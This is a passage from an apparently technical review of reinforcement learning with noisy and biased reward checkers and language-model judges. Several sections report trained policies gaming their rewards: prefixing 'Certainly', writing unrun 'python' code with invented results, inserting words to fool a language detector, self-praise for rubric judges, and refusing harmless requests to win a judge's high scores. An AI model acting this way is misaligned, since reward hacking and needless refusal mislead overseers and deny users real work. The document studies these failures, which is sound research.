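They also argue that flipping single responses would only slow training, but this conflicts with the MBPP results, possibly because the training algorithms differ. Lv and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization, which compares each response with an expected reward from a second network instead of normalizing within the group. Flipping responses one at a time then leaves the same average signal as flipping them all together, and independent errors partly cancel across the four responses. In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes independent flips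 more harmful.

### Larger losses from independent flips

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on Python tasks for two passes over the data and varied J. Validation accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as their theory predicts. But by the end of training, the noisy runs had still not caught up with training on clean rewards. At a J of 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

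El Mansouri and colleagues found a far wider range of losses. They trained five small policies with Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and flipped rewards at random, independently for each response. The two smallest policies trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the others on MATH, a harder set. The table gives final accuracy in per cent at 10% false acceptances and 20% false rejections (J = 0.7), and at 30% false acceptances and 40% false rejections (J = 0.3). The "Corrected" results use their method for repairing the reward, explained below.

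| Policy | Clean | J = 0.7 | J = 0.7, corrected | J = 0.3 | J = 0.3, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 62.2 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.9 | 39.7 | 43.3 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.8 | 51.0 | 51.7 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.2 | 39.5 | 45.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |

Without the correction, losses ranged from 0.2 points, for Llama-3.2-3B at a J of 0.3, to 30.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B at a J of 0.1. Each setting used a single random seed, and some results look like chance. Llama-3.2-3B did better with the heavier noise than with the lighter, and Llama-3.2-1B with the correction beat its clean run by more than five points. The authors suggest that the correction may act as a regularizer, keeping the policy from fitting its training data too closely, but a second seed would be needed to distinguish this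 effect from chance.

Noise can also damage abilities that the training doesn't target. Gupta and Joshi report that when Cai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics with uncorrected noisy rewards, the model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

### Correcting for a known error rate

If a trainer knows how often the checker errs in each direction, a simple formula makes the reward right on average:

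corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J

Suppose a checker accepts 20% of wrong responses (the false-positive rate, FPR) and rejects 30% of correct ones, so J is 0.5. An accepted response gets a reward of (1 − 0.2)/0.5 = 1.6, and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.2)/0.5 = −0.4. Correct responses average 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0, which are the rewards a perfect checker would give.

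In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group mean removes the FPR term, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. It cannot identify wrong verdicts, and it multiplies the noise by the same factor. In ordinary GRPO the correction has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels that factor. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be under a perfect checker, which they calculate by taking the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracting the part that the flips should have added.

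The correction raised accuracy in all 16 Dr. GRPO settings with injected noise, by 0.5 to 15.5 points. It's not obvious why multiplying by a constant helps so much, because the optimizer, a variant of Adam, largely cancels any constant factor in the gradient. The constant does increase the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty, and it changes how often the gradient exceeds the trainer's limit on its size. Lowering the KL penalty by a factor of J would be an easy way to test whether the first effect explains the gain.

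In the same paper, Qwen3-0.6B trained with ordinary GRPO and a learned reward model reached 76.5% without correction and 72.8% with corrected rewards but the usual standard deviation. By the paper's algebra, these two methods give identical advantages. The 3.7-point drop therefore more likely reflects variation between runs, although the paper presents it as support for its theory. Gains of two or three points elsewhere in the paper are weak evidence for the same reason.

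#### Estimating the error rates

The rates of injected errors are known exactly, but a real checker's error rates have to be estimated from labelled examples. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the GSM8K training data, about 1,500 problems, and changed numbers in half of the correct solutions to make them wrong. They then counted the reward model's mistakes. By their bound, a sample of this size is enough to estimate J to within about 0.11 with 95% confidence. With the estimated rates, Llama-3.2-1B gained the most, rising from 52.5% to 59.2%.

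The estimate applies to solutions with altered numbers, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot. It also gives one pair of error rates for all problems, although checkers often err more on hard ones and the rates can change as the policy improves.

According to Gupta and Joshi, a version by Cai and colleagues needs only the false-rejection rate. The trainer estimates this rate during training by sending about 10% of rejected responses to a small second checker. When the injected errors were rejections of correct answers because of their format, this version raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2.

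### Noise added on purpose

*ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) added noise to an accurate reward to improve training, whereas the experiments described above treat noise as harmful. The checkers return whole numbers such as 0 or 1, and the trainer adds a small random number with mean zero to each response's reward before computing advantages. On average across the paper's experiments, training with the added noise matched ordinary GRPO's performance in about a tenth of the steps, and was about 4% better after a similar amount of training.

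Small noise hardly changes the advantages in groups with both correct and wrong responses. If half the responses are correct, their rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 shrinks the average advantages by only about 0.5%. When all responses in a group get the same reward, ordinary GRPO makes no update, but even tiny noise produces a full-sized random update. *ReDit* is therefore almost the same as ordinary GRPO plus random updates on these tied groups.

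Wei and colleagues explain the benefit of the noise with a theorem that a policy learns slowly when its rewards have little variance. But the variance in that theorem comes from differences between the scores that a fixed reward function gives to different responses. Independent noise adds variance without adding such differences. Wei and colleagues also suggest that the noise gives varied rewards to partly correct responses, but it is just as likely to raise the reward of a completely wrong response as of a nearly correct one.

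*ReDit*'s observation about gradients is more promising. In ordinary GRPO runs, the gradient often shrank almost to zero when most groups were tied, then jumped when a few responses changed from wrong to correct. Adding noise made the gradient's size steadier. Optimizers such as Adam divide each step by the recent size of the gradient, so the first large gradient after a run of near-zero ones produces an oversized step. Random updates in between would prevent that. If this explanation is right, *ReDit* should help less in a trainer that replaces tied groups with informative ones, because the gradient would not shrink to near zero.

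The choice of model may matter too. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which entirely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The *ReDit* runs that show the steadier gradients used Qwen2.5-7B, a related model, so some of the gain from *ReDit* could have the same cause.

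*ReDit* also doesn't fit easily with the explanation above for the MBPP results, because random updates on tied groups seemed to help in *ReDit* but do harm on MBPP. The updates were different, though. A single flip among 16 correct programs pushes hard against one of them, while bell-shaped noise spreads smaller pushes over the whole group. Nobody has compared the two in the same training setup, so it is unclear whether noise in tied groups helps or harms.

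### Why the losses range from under 1 point to 31

| Study | What flips together | J | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Whole group | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Plesner and colleagues | One response | 0.8 | 2.1 and 4.9 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | One response | 0.8 | 3.2 and 5.6 |
| Lv and colleagues | Whole question | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Rad and colleagues | One response | 0.3 | 4.8 and 6.2 |
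| El Mansouri and colleagues | One response | 0.3 | 0.2 to 27.4 |

The pattern of the errors explains much of the disagreement at low noise. With independent flips at a J of 0.8, performance fell by similar amounts in the MBPP and GSM8K runs, even though they used different tasks, models and training algorithms. The finding that 20% noise reduces performance by less than a point holds only for flips that affect a whole group.

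At a J of 0.3, losses ranged from 0.2 to 27.4 points within one study, so the policy, the task and chance must also matter. But no model family is consistently more robust. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the runs by Lv and colleagues, while in the runs by El Mansouri and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B lost the least and Qwen3-4B lost the most. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found Qwen models more robust than Llama models, but the errors in that study came from wrong answer keys that stayed the same throughout training.

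Longer training gives errors more chances to cancel. In 260 steps of 48 problems each, the MBPP policy trained on every problem about 33 times, with new flips each time, whereas Rad and colleagues made only two passes over their data. Larger groups also make each update less noisy, and the MBPP run used 16 responses per group, against five in the noise-correction study.

El Mansouri and colleagues also trained without clipping, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that this may account for part of the large losses. In a short test with Llama-3.2-1B, restoring standard clipping raised the accuracy of noisy runs by about six points at each of three noise levels, and much tighter clipping lowered it. Their conclusion is plausible, but the test didn't include clean runs, and clipping might have helped those just as much.

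The KL penalty, Gupta and Joshi's other explanation, is unlikely to account for a loss of 31 points, because it was only 0.01 in these runs. In theory, a penalty makes a policy trained on noisy rewards settle at a lower accuracy. But for Dr. GRPO, the idealized calculation multiplies the odds of a correct response by e^(J/β), where β is the size of the penalty. Even at a J of 0.1, that is a factor of about 22,000, enough to take a policy from 30% accuracy to above 99.9%. A real policy can't adjust its answers to each prompt as freely as the calculation assumes, but slow learning from noisy updates is still a more likely explanation.

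### From flipped verdicts to judge scores

When a judge scores each response in a separate call, its noise is independent across the group. The results with independent flips are therefore the most relevant, although those with whole-group flips are more reassuring. A judge would produce a whole-group flip only if it reversed the entire ranking, for instance by treating 1 as the best score for every response. A rubric judge that sometimes misjudges single criteria is closest to the setting in which each unit test flips separately, which lowered Qwen3 8B's performance the most.

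Flips and graded noise can be compared by how much each shrinks GRPO's average advantages. For a policy that is right half the time, independent flips at rate p multiply the average advantages by 1 − 2p. Judge noise as large as the spread of quality within the group multiplies them by 0.71, which is equivalent to a flip rate of about 15%. The noise and spread in the earlier calculation from Sunkavalli's essay scores are equivalent to a flip rate of about 16%. Averaging four judge calls per response would lower that to about 5%.

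By this conversion, a judge that noisy could lower final accuracy by a few points, and by more than ten in some setups. In the study by El Mansouri and colleagues, the setting closest to a 15% flip rate lowered accuracy by between 1.8 and 12.8 points. But flips and judge noise affect different responses, so they may not do the same harm even when the shrinkage is equal.

An injected flip always turns the best possible reward into the worst or the reverse, and it is as likely to hit a perfect response as a nearly correct one. Judge noise mostly changes scores by small amounts, and when a judge must accept or reject, its verdicts vary most on borderline responses. Suppose a judge accepts clearly good responses 98% of the time, clearly bad ones 2% of the time and borderline ones half the time. In a group of clearly good and clearly bad responses, its verdicts have almost no noise. In a group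 of eight borderline responses, its verdicts are random and all eight agree less than 1% of the time, so the policy nearly always gets a random update. If a quarter of all responses are borderline, the judge disagrees with its own more common verdict 14% of the time overall, but randomly flipping 14% of rewards would add too much noise to the first kind of group and too little to the second.

Judge noise can also matter more as training goes on. As the policy improves, its responses may become more alike and the gaps in quality between them may narrow, so the same noise distorts more of the ranking. In these experiments, the rate of injected flips stayed constant and a correct response was always worth one point more than a wrong one. The experiments could therefore understate the harm from judge noise late in a long run.

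*ReDit* comes closest to judge noise as defined here, because it adds independent errors with a mean of zero to each response's score. But those scores come from an accurate checker, and the errors mainly affect groups of responses with tied scores. A more direct test would add graded noise of realistic size to a graded reward, but no experiment in this section does this.

Lv and colleagues also trained on open-ended questions, using learned reward models instead of answer keys. GPT-4o compared the resulting policies on 200 questions. The policy trained with an 85%-accurate reward model only narrowly beat the one trained with a 75%-accurate model, with a win rate 4 percentage points above its loss rate, but a 65%-accurate model produced a clearly worse policy. Training seems to tolerate moderate error here too, but the error is bias rather than noise, because such a reward model gives the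 same response the same score every time.

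## Training with persistent errors: the comparison with bias

In the flipping experiments, errors were random, so the policy could not learn to cause or avoid them, as it can with an exploitable bias. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and persistent errors on the same task. The researchers trained two policies, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program checked each response against the correct answer, and the researchers added one type of error to its verdicts in each run. Each of the 500 training steps used new questions, and the policy wrote four responses to each question.

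The table gives the percentage of 500 new questions that each policy then answered correctly in one attempt:

| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong responses | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong responses | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 20% of correct responses | 85.3 | 89.2 |
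| Rejects a random 50% of correct responses | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Rejects correct responses with a certain formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct responses without that marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that random errors delay training but have little effect on the final result. That holds for Qwen, which lost at most 3.4 points, but OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its correct responses. Persistently accepting wrong responses did much more damage. With "Certainly", accuracy levelled off 21 and 39 points below the clean runs, and with "python", both policies ended far worse than before training. The pattern was the same with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter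 OLMo model.

The "Certainly" policy kept most of its ability, at least with Qwen. It solved 90.0% of questions when given 16 attempts at each, compared with 91.0% for the policy trained with clean rewards. It had become less reliable because it could earn rewards from the checker without being right every time.

The two kinds of error are difficult to compare at the same rate, because only the random error rate stays constant during training. When the checker accepted answers that were close to correct, its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every response then received a reward of 1, so the responses within each group tied and learning stopped.

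### How a rare trigger can ruin a policy

The policy learned different behavior from the two keywords. With "Certainly", it put the word at the start and then did mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", it wrote code that was never run and then made up a result.

The theory based on J does not predict this collapse, because J can't be negative when the checker accepts every correct response. But the theory assumes that all wrong responses have the same chance of acceptance. Here, a wrong response with the keyword always earned a reward, while an ordinary attempt at the sum initially earned one only about a fifth of the time.

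For the same reason, a low initial error rate offers little protection. If 1% of a policy's responses contain the keyword at the start of training and that share doubles every 20 steps, it exceeds 60% after 120 steps. Yet before training, this checker would look much better than one that accepts a random 20% of wrong responses.

To predict which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

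C(t) = (1/|S_t|) Σ A*_i, summed over the responses i in S_t

S_t is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and A*_i is the advantage that response i would get from a perfect checker. For example, if one of four responses is correct, a perfect checker gives it an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If the correct response and one wrong response contain the trigger, the trigger's conditional advantage in that group is 0.58. A positive value means the trigger tends to appear in better responses.

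They then trained about 60 OLMo policies, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of their examples show the range of outcomes:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.011 | 72% |
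| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.033 | 68% |

Gupta and Joshi summarize the finding as a drop in accuracy that follows the product of the trigger's frequency and its conditional advantage. Egashira and colleagues do not multiply the two factors, and the product predicts accuracy poorly in the examples, where accuracy goes from 2% to 89% and then down to 68% as the product rises. It works better to classify triggers by both factors. A frequent trigger with a negative conditional advantage leads to collapse, a less frequent one fades, and a trigger with a positive conditional advantage spreads along with correct answers and causes a plateau.

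They say such a phrase fades because correct answers do not reinforce it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the checker accepts every response containing the phrase, so those responses never get a negative advantage. The phrase may disappear because learning to calculate correctly changes how the policy writes. The test also covered only phrases in 5% to 15% of initial responses, with one run each, so it is weak evidence about much rarer triggers.

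A further experiment shows that a checker with fewer errors can produce worse policies. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of nearly correct answers that the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the true value. This lowered the initial false-positive rate, but both policies did worse, especially OLMo. Suppose the correct answer is 100 and a policy makes small mistakes. If the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, the policy's answers are most likely to be accepted when they center on 100. If it accepts only 100 to 110, they are more likely to be accepted when they center on 105.

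### Persistent errors that did little harm

A policy can escape a persistent false negative by changing its style. Rejecting correct responses with the formula marker lowered OLMo's score by only 0.5 points, much less than rejecting half of its correct responses at random. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every response in English, which at first included nearly all correct responses. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved. OLMo instead learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both counted as successes because the answers were correct, though a user might not consider them successes. Changing style does not help a policy if the checker rejects every response on a subject.

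Some false positives are also hard to exploit. When the checker accepted wrong answers in responses of a certain length, its false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and training was only delayed. An error's effect also depends on the policy's starting point. A small instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the error tied to that word had no effect on it. But the same model collapsed under most versions of the closeness error, which had caused only a plateau in the base models.

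Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested persistent errors with a real rubric judge. They added 0.5 to its score when a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a particular word. Their policy, Qwen3-4B, exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. The two exceptions were the bonuses for blessing phrases in instruction-following tasks and for a special format in medical tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare for the policy to find in time, so longer training might have changed the result.

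The policy began to exploit a bias sooner when the rewarded feature was more common in successful responses. In the instruction-following runs, it began to exploit favoured words at step 116, a favoured format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. Self-praise had the weakest link with success and did the most damage. The policy's score on an instruction-following test was 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a bonus, and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bonus. This fits the findings on conditional advantage, since a feature that is common in successful responses spreads easily but displaces less good work.

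### Can noise blunt an exploitable bias?

Egashira and colleagues also made the keyword errors intermittent. When "python" triggered acceptance only 80% of the time, training was slow but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policies did not exploit the keyword, and their accuracy was close to that of a clean run.

Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a conditional advantage that is too low. But by the definition above, conditional advantage depends only on a perfect checker's verdicts, so it is the same whether the trigger works every time or half the time. The average reward explains the result more simply. A wrong response with the keyword earns 0.5 on average and a correct response earns 1, so doing the sum gives a higher average reward once the policy gets more than half of its sums right. Qwen could already do that before training when it sampled at a temperature of 0.6 instead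 of 1.

At 80%, a wrong response with the keyword earns 0.8 on average, so doing the sum without the keyword earns more only if the policy gets more than 80% right. But a correct response with the keyword earns 1, so some reward for correctness remains. This could explain why Qwen's accuracy first fell and then recovered after about step 100.

These runs don't show that noise protects against bias, because making the trigger intermittent reduces the bias as well as adding noise. A fairer test would compare a trigger that half the time earns a reward of 1 with one that always earns 0.5. Both would have the same bias, but only the first would be noisy.

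*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the two. The researchers left out a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, using the same selection for every response in a group. Before division by the standard deviation, this only rescales the expected advantages. The average incentive to exploit a criterion therefore keeps its relative size, while individual updates become noisier. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, supplied a reference score.

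By step 600, the reference score of a Qwen3-8B policy on science questions had fallen from its peak by 21.5 points without dropout and by 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped at each step. Averaged over the last 200 steps, the reference score was 50.4 without dropout and 57.4 with it. On medical questions, the average was 28.2 without dropout and 30.1 with it. Training rewards were about the same with and without dropout, so slower learning is unlikely to explain the difference in reference scores.

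Randomly leaving out a criterion for a whole group of responses seems to weaken exploitation without stopping it. This keeps the comparison between responses fair, but noise in the judge raises some scores and lowers others at random, so a trainer can't expect the same benefit from a noisier judge.

### Wrong answer keys

A checker can also make persistent errors because its answer key is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, call such errors noise, but a checker with a wrong key rejects the correct answer every time. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems whose keys were the model's own wrong answers, taken from earlier work that had reported large gains from training on wrong answers. They found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong keys were correct, and removed them.

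When every answer key was wrong, accuracy was 8.5 to 10 percentage points lower than with correct keys, and about the same as or lower than with a reward that checked only the answer's format. But the average training reward was 149% higher than with correct keys, because the wrong keys matched answers the model already tended to give. Training made those answers more likely and narrowed the range of solutions the model tried. With several attempts at each problem, the trained model's solve rate was up to 6.1 percentage points lower than the original model's.

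The loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% of answer keys wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong. At the lower end of that range, the loss is no worse than in many results with random flips. With half the keys wrong, ordinary GRPO still learned, and the best modified algorithms came within 3.1 points of clean training on one benchmark. Wrong keys do less harm than random flips at 50% because half the questions still have perfect rewards, while random flips at that rate leave no information about correctness in the reward. So persistent errors are not always worse than random ones, even when they follow the policy's own mistakes.

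Zhu and Kang also replaced the keys with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, which then stayed fixed. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model, a worse result than with the model's own mistakes. Almost no response would match its key, so in most groups all the responses would tie. Occasionally, one response in a group of 16 would match by luck and get an advantage of 3.87.

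Human errors were similarly harmful. Zhu and Kang checked 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 62% of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate after training on the original answer keys than on the corrected ones. A noise-correction method did not reliably help, because it is designed for errors that are unrelated to the question. A language-model judge that makes the same errors as the policy could do similar harm, because it would reward those errors.

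### When the reward and the reference score part

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used judges whose biases were unknown. They trained small Qwen3 judges to reproduce the scores, from 0 to 9, of a larger reference model, gpt-oss-120b. They then used the small judges' scores as rewards to train three policies. Some judges gave only a score, while others reasoned before scoring, and most of the reasoning judges had been trained on the reference model's reasoning.

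| Judge | Agreement with the reference (alpha) | Reference score late in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 0.878 | Falling |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 0.897 | Falling |
| 8B, reasoning, not trained on the reference's reasoning | 0.860 | Falling |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the reference's reasoning | 0.859 | Rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the reference's reasoning | 0.893 | Rising |

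With score-only judges of every size, most policies eventually reached the maximum training reward of 9 while their reference scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Agreement measured before training did not predict the outcome. Two reasoning judges had agreement of 0.859 and 0.860, but only one led to a rising reference score.

But the rising scores did not mean better responses. When Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from a Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge, they found that it consistently refused harmless requests, in a way that led the reference model to score the refusals highly. The same policy won nearly 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark judged by a different model, GPT-4.1. Researchers have also found, without training a policy, many ways to make judges approve worthless responses. A reference score can reveal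 that a policy is exploiting a judge's weakness only if the reference model does not share that weakness, and a judge trained to imitate the reference is especially likely to have the same weaknesses.

### Does the kind of error matter more than the rate?

Gupta and Joshi's review of 58 studies concludes that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In their account, random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the policy can trigger cause a plateau or collapse. They place wrong answer keys in a third category, persistent errors that the policy can't exploit. That classification is debatable because Zhu and Kang's policy earned more reward from wrong keys than from correct ones. However, the policy couldn't reuse the same trick on different questions.

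The clearest example of a harmless persistent error is a set of unit tests that passed some incorrect programs. These tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2, and their false positives did not increase over 800 steps. At the other extreme, five of ten runs with the same accept-or-reject judge collapsed, though the runs differed only in their random seed. The judge's initial error rate can't explain why some runs collapsed and others didn't. It was probably chance that some policies found the judge's weakness and others did not.

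The error rate still matters. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. They therefore describe the rate as determining how much harm each kind of error does. Accepting wrong answers is more dangerous than rejecting correct ones, and language-model judges tend to err in that direction. On one mathematics benchmark, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

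The review covers 58 studies, but its evidence for the ranking is narrow. Gupta and Joshi took the distinction between random and persistent errors from Egashira and colleagues and applied it to the other studies, most of which did not compare the two directly. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The review supports the claim that an exploitable error can be disastrous even if it is rare at first. But it compares the direction of effects, not their size, so it does not support a general estimate of how much worse bias is than noise.

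### Why averaging calls does not repair these failures

Liu and colleagues used the judge's expected score as the reward, which in effect averaged over the scores the judge could have sampled. The score-only judges' rewards therefore had no sampling noise, but the policies still exploited them.

Averaging also can't lower the reward for a keyword that the judge accepts on every call. If the judge accepts the keyword only on some calls, however, the way a trainer combines the calls matters. Suppose a judge always accepts correct responses and accepts wrong ones with a certain keyword 80% of the time. The mean of many calls is 1 for a correct response and about 0.8 for a wrong one with the keyword, so the correct response still earns more. A majority vote over five calls accepts the wrong response 94% of the time, and with more calls the two responses earn almost the same reward. Voting would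 bring the judge closer to the version that always accepts the keyword, which caused a collapse in the arithmetic experiments, but nobody has tested this in training.

Correcting a persistent error requires information from a source that does not share it. Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty checker with a perfect one. When they used the perfect checker at every tenth step, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. With the "python" error, the policy still collapsed under this schedule, but it did not collapse when they used the perfect checker at every second step. In most of these runs, the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct answers. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so nearly all further learning came from the perfect checker's steps.

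## Training runs that change the judge

Researchers who inject errors into a reward know exactly what they have added. A real judge's scores contain both noise and bias, and replacing the judge or changing its instructions usually changes both.

### A judge in place of unit tests

Plesner and colleagues repeated their programming experiment with a language model in place of the unit tests. The judge read each program and predicted whether it would pass each test. The researchers could still run the real tests to see how good the policy, Qwen3 8B, had become. They made one run with each of two judges:

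| Source of the training reward | Best score on real tests | Last score |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| 30B judge | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| 4B judge | 0.704 | 0.652 |
| (Before training) | 0.487 | – |

Both judges ran at temperature 0, so most of their error was probably bias. The 4B judge did more damage than randomly flipping the verdicts of 40% of groups, which gave an average best score of 0.817. The policy trained with the 4B judge peaked on the real tests at step 39, and then its test score fell while the judge's reward kept rising, as happens when a policy exploits a bias. This pattern doesn't prove exploitation, because the rewards came from training problems and the test scores from validation problems, and Plesner and colleagues did not identify any trick the policy had learned.

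Both judges recognized more than 90% of passes, but the 4B judge had lower precision, meaning that a larger share of the passes it predicted were wrong. Precision also depends on how often the policy's programs pass their tests. Suppose a judge recognizes 95% of passes and mistakes 30% of failures for passes. Its precision is 93% when programs pass 80% of their tests, but only 76% when they pass half. The 4B judge's low precision could therefore be partly a result of its weak policy.

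Changing the training method can partly make up for a weak judge. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small Qwen policy learned grade-school mathematics from judges of different sizes. With a penalty on large gradients, the policy did as well with a 1.5B judge as with a larger judge and no penalty.

### Changing the format of the verdict

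Zhang and colleagues kept the judge fixed and changed what they asked it to return. In their standard format, the judge checks one criterion per call, writes a critique and then answers true or false. They tried three changes: replacing the true-or-false answer with a rating from 0 to 10, moving the critique after the verdict or removing it, and checking all the criteria in one call.

The experiments covered eight training settings, combining two small policies (Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B), two judges (Qwen2.5-3B and the stronger GPT-OSS-20B), and two types of question (medical and scientific). Testing each policy on two question sets gave 16 comparisons for each change. GPT-OSS-120B supplied the reference scores.

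To measure repeatability, they took responses that the policies had written during training and judged each one five times on every criterion. This avoids the main weakness of the studies of fixed benchmark texts, where the responses differ from each other more than responses in a training group do. They used the repeated judgments only for this measurement, and the training reward always used one verdict per criterion.

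The table compares each format with the standard one. The last column gives the average over the 16 comparisons in points, where one point is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Format | Repeatability | Response pairs with tied rewards | Better policy | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 | Higher in 7 of 8 settings | Fewer in 8 of 8 | 10 of 16 | +0.7 |
| Verdict without critique | Highest of the three critique formats | More in 6 of 8 | 8 of 16 | +0.3 |
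| Verdict, then critique | Lower than without a critique | More in 6 of 8 | 12 of 16 | +0.9 |
| All criteria in one call | Lower in 7 of 8 | More in 7 of 8 | 6 of 16 | −0.8 |

In the comparisons of ratings and of batched criteria, the more repeatable format also produced better policies. The bare verdict, which omits the critique, was the most repeatable format, but policies trained with it were hardly better than those trained with the standard format.

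All the average changes are small. If ratings made no difference, they would still win at least 10 of 16 independent comparisons 23% of the time, and these comparisons aren't independent, since each policy appears in two of them. The result for GPT-OSS-20B is more convincing, because ratings won seven of eight comparisons with that judge, compared with three of eight with the smaller one.

#### What the repeatability figures measure

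Zhang and colleagues compared the five verdicts on a criterion in all ten possible pairs and averaged

agreement = 1 − |v_a − v_b|

Here v is either a true-or-false verdict, coded as 1 or 0, or a rating divided by 10. If a judge answers true three times and false twice, its agreement is 40%. If it returns ratings of 5, 5, 6, 6 and 6, its agreement is 94%. The reward does vary much less in the second case, but a judge that gives every response a 5 or a 6 has high agreement even if it ranks them almost at random.

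With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings but usually produced better policies. Zhang and colleagues conclude that better judgments don't always make better training rewards. However, they measured a verdict's accuracy by whether it matched the majority verdict of three stronger models, and a rating's accuracy by its distance from those models' average rating. A judge whose ratings are all one point too high loses accuracy, yet it ranks the responses correctly and its error cancels in GRPO. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from how accuracy was measured.

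The noise in the total reward also depends on how strongly errors on different criteria are correlated, which agreement on single criteria doesn't measure. Suppose a rubric has eight equally weighted criteria, and each verdict has a noise of 0.4. If the errors are independent, as they should be with separate calls, the noise in the reward is 0.4/√8, or 0.14. In a batched call, one misreading can affect several verdicts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the noise in the reward is 0.30. Batching could therefore make the reward much noisier than the drop in agreement per criterion suggests.

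#### Tied rewards as a rival explanation

Ratings reduced ties between responses as well as noise in the judge's scores. Suppose a criterion asks for a dose and how often to take it. A response that gives only the dose and one that gives neither both fail a true-or-false check, but a rating judge might give the first a 5 and the second a 0, and the policy can learn from that difference. Because both changes happened together, the experiment can't show which of them improved the policies.

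The batching results fit the explanation based on ties. With the small judge on science questions, batching raised the share of tied pairs from 33% to 57% for one policy and from 26% to 64% for the other. The policies lost 1.7 points on average. On medical questions, the same judge's ties rose by only about three percentage points and the policies lost 0.7 points. But batching also made the small judge more likely to answer true, especially for criteria in the early and middle parts of the rubric, so its bias changed too.

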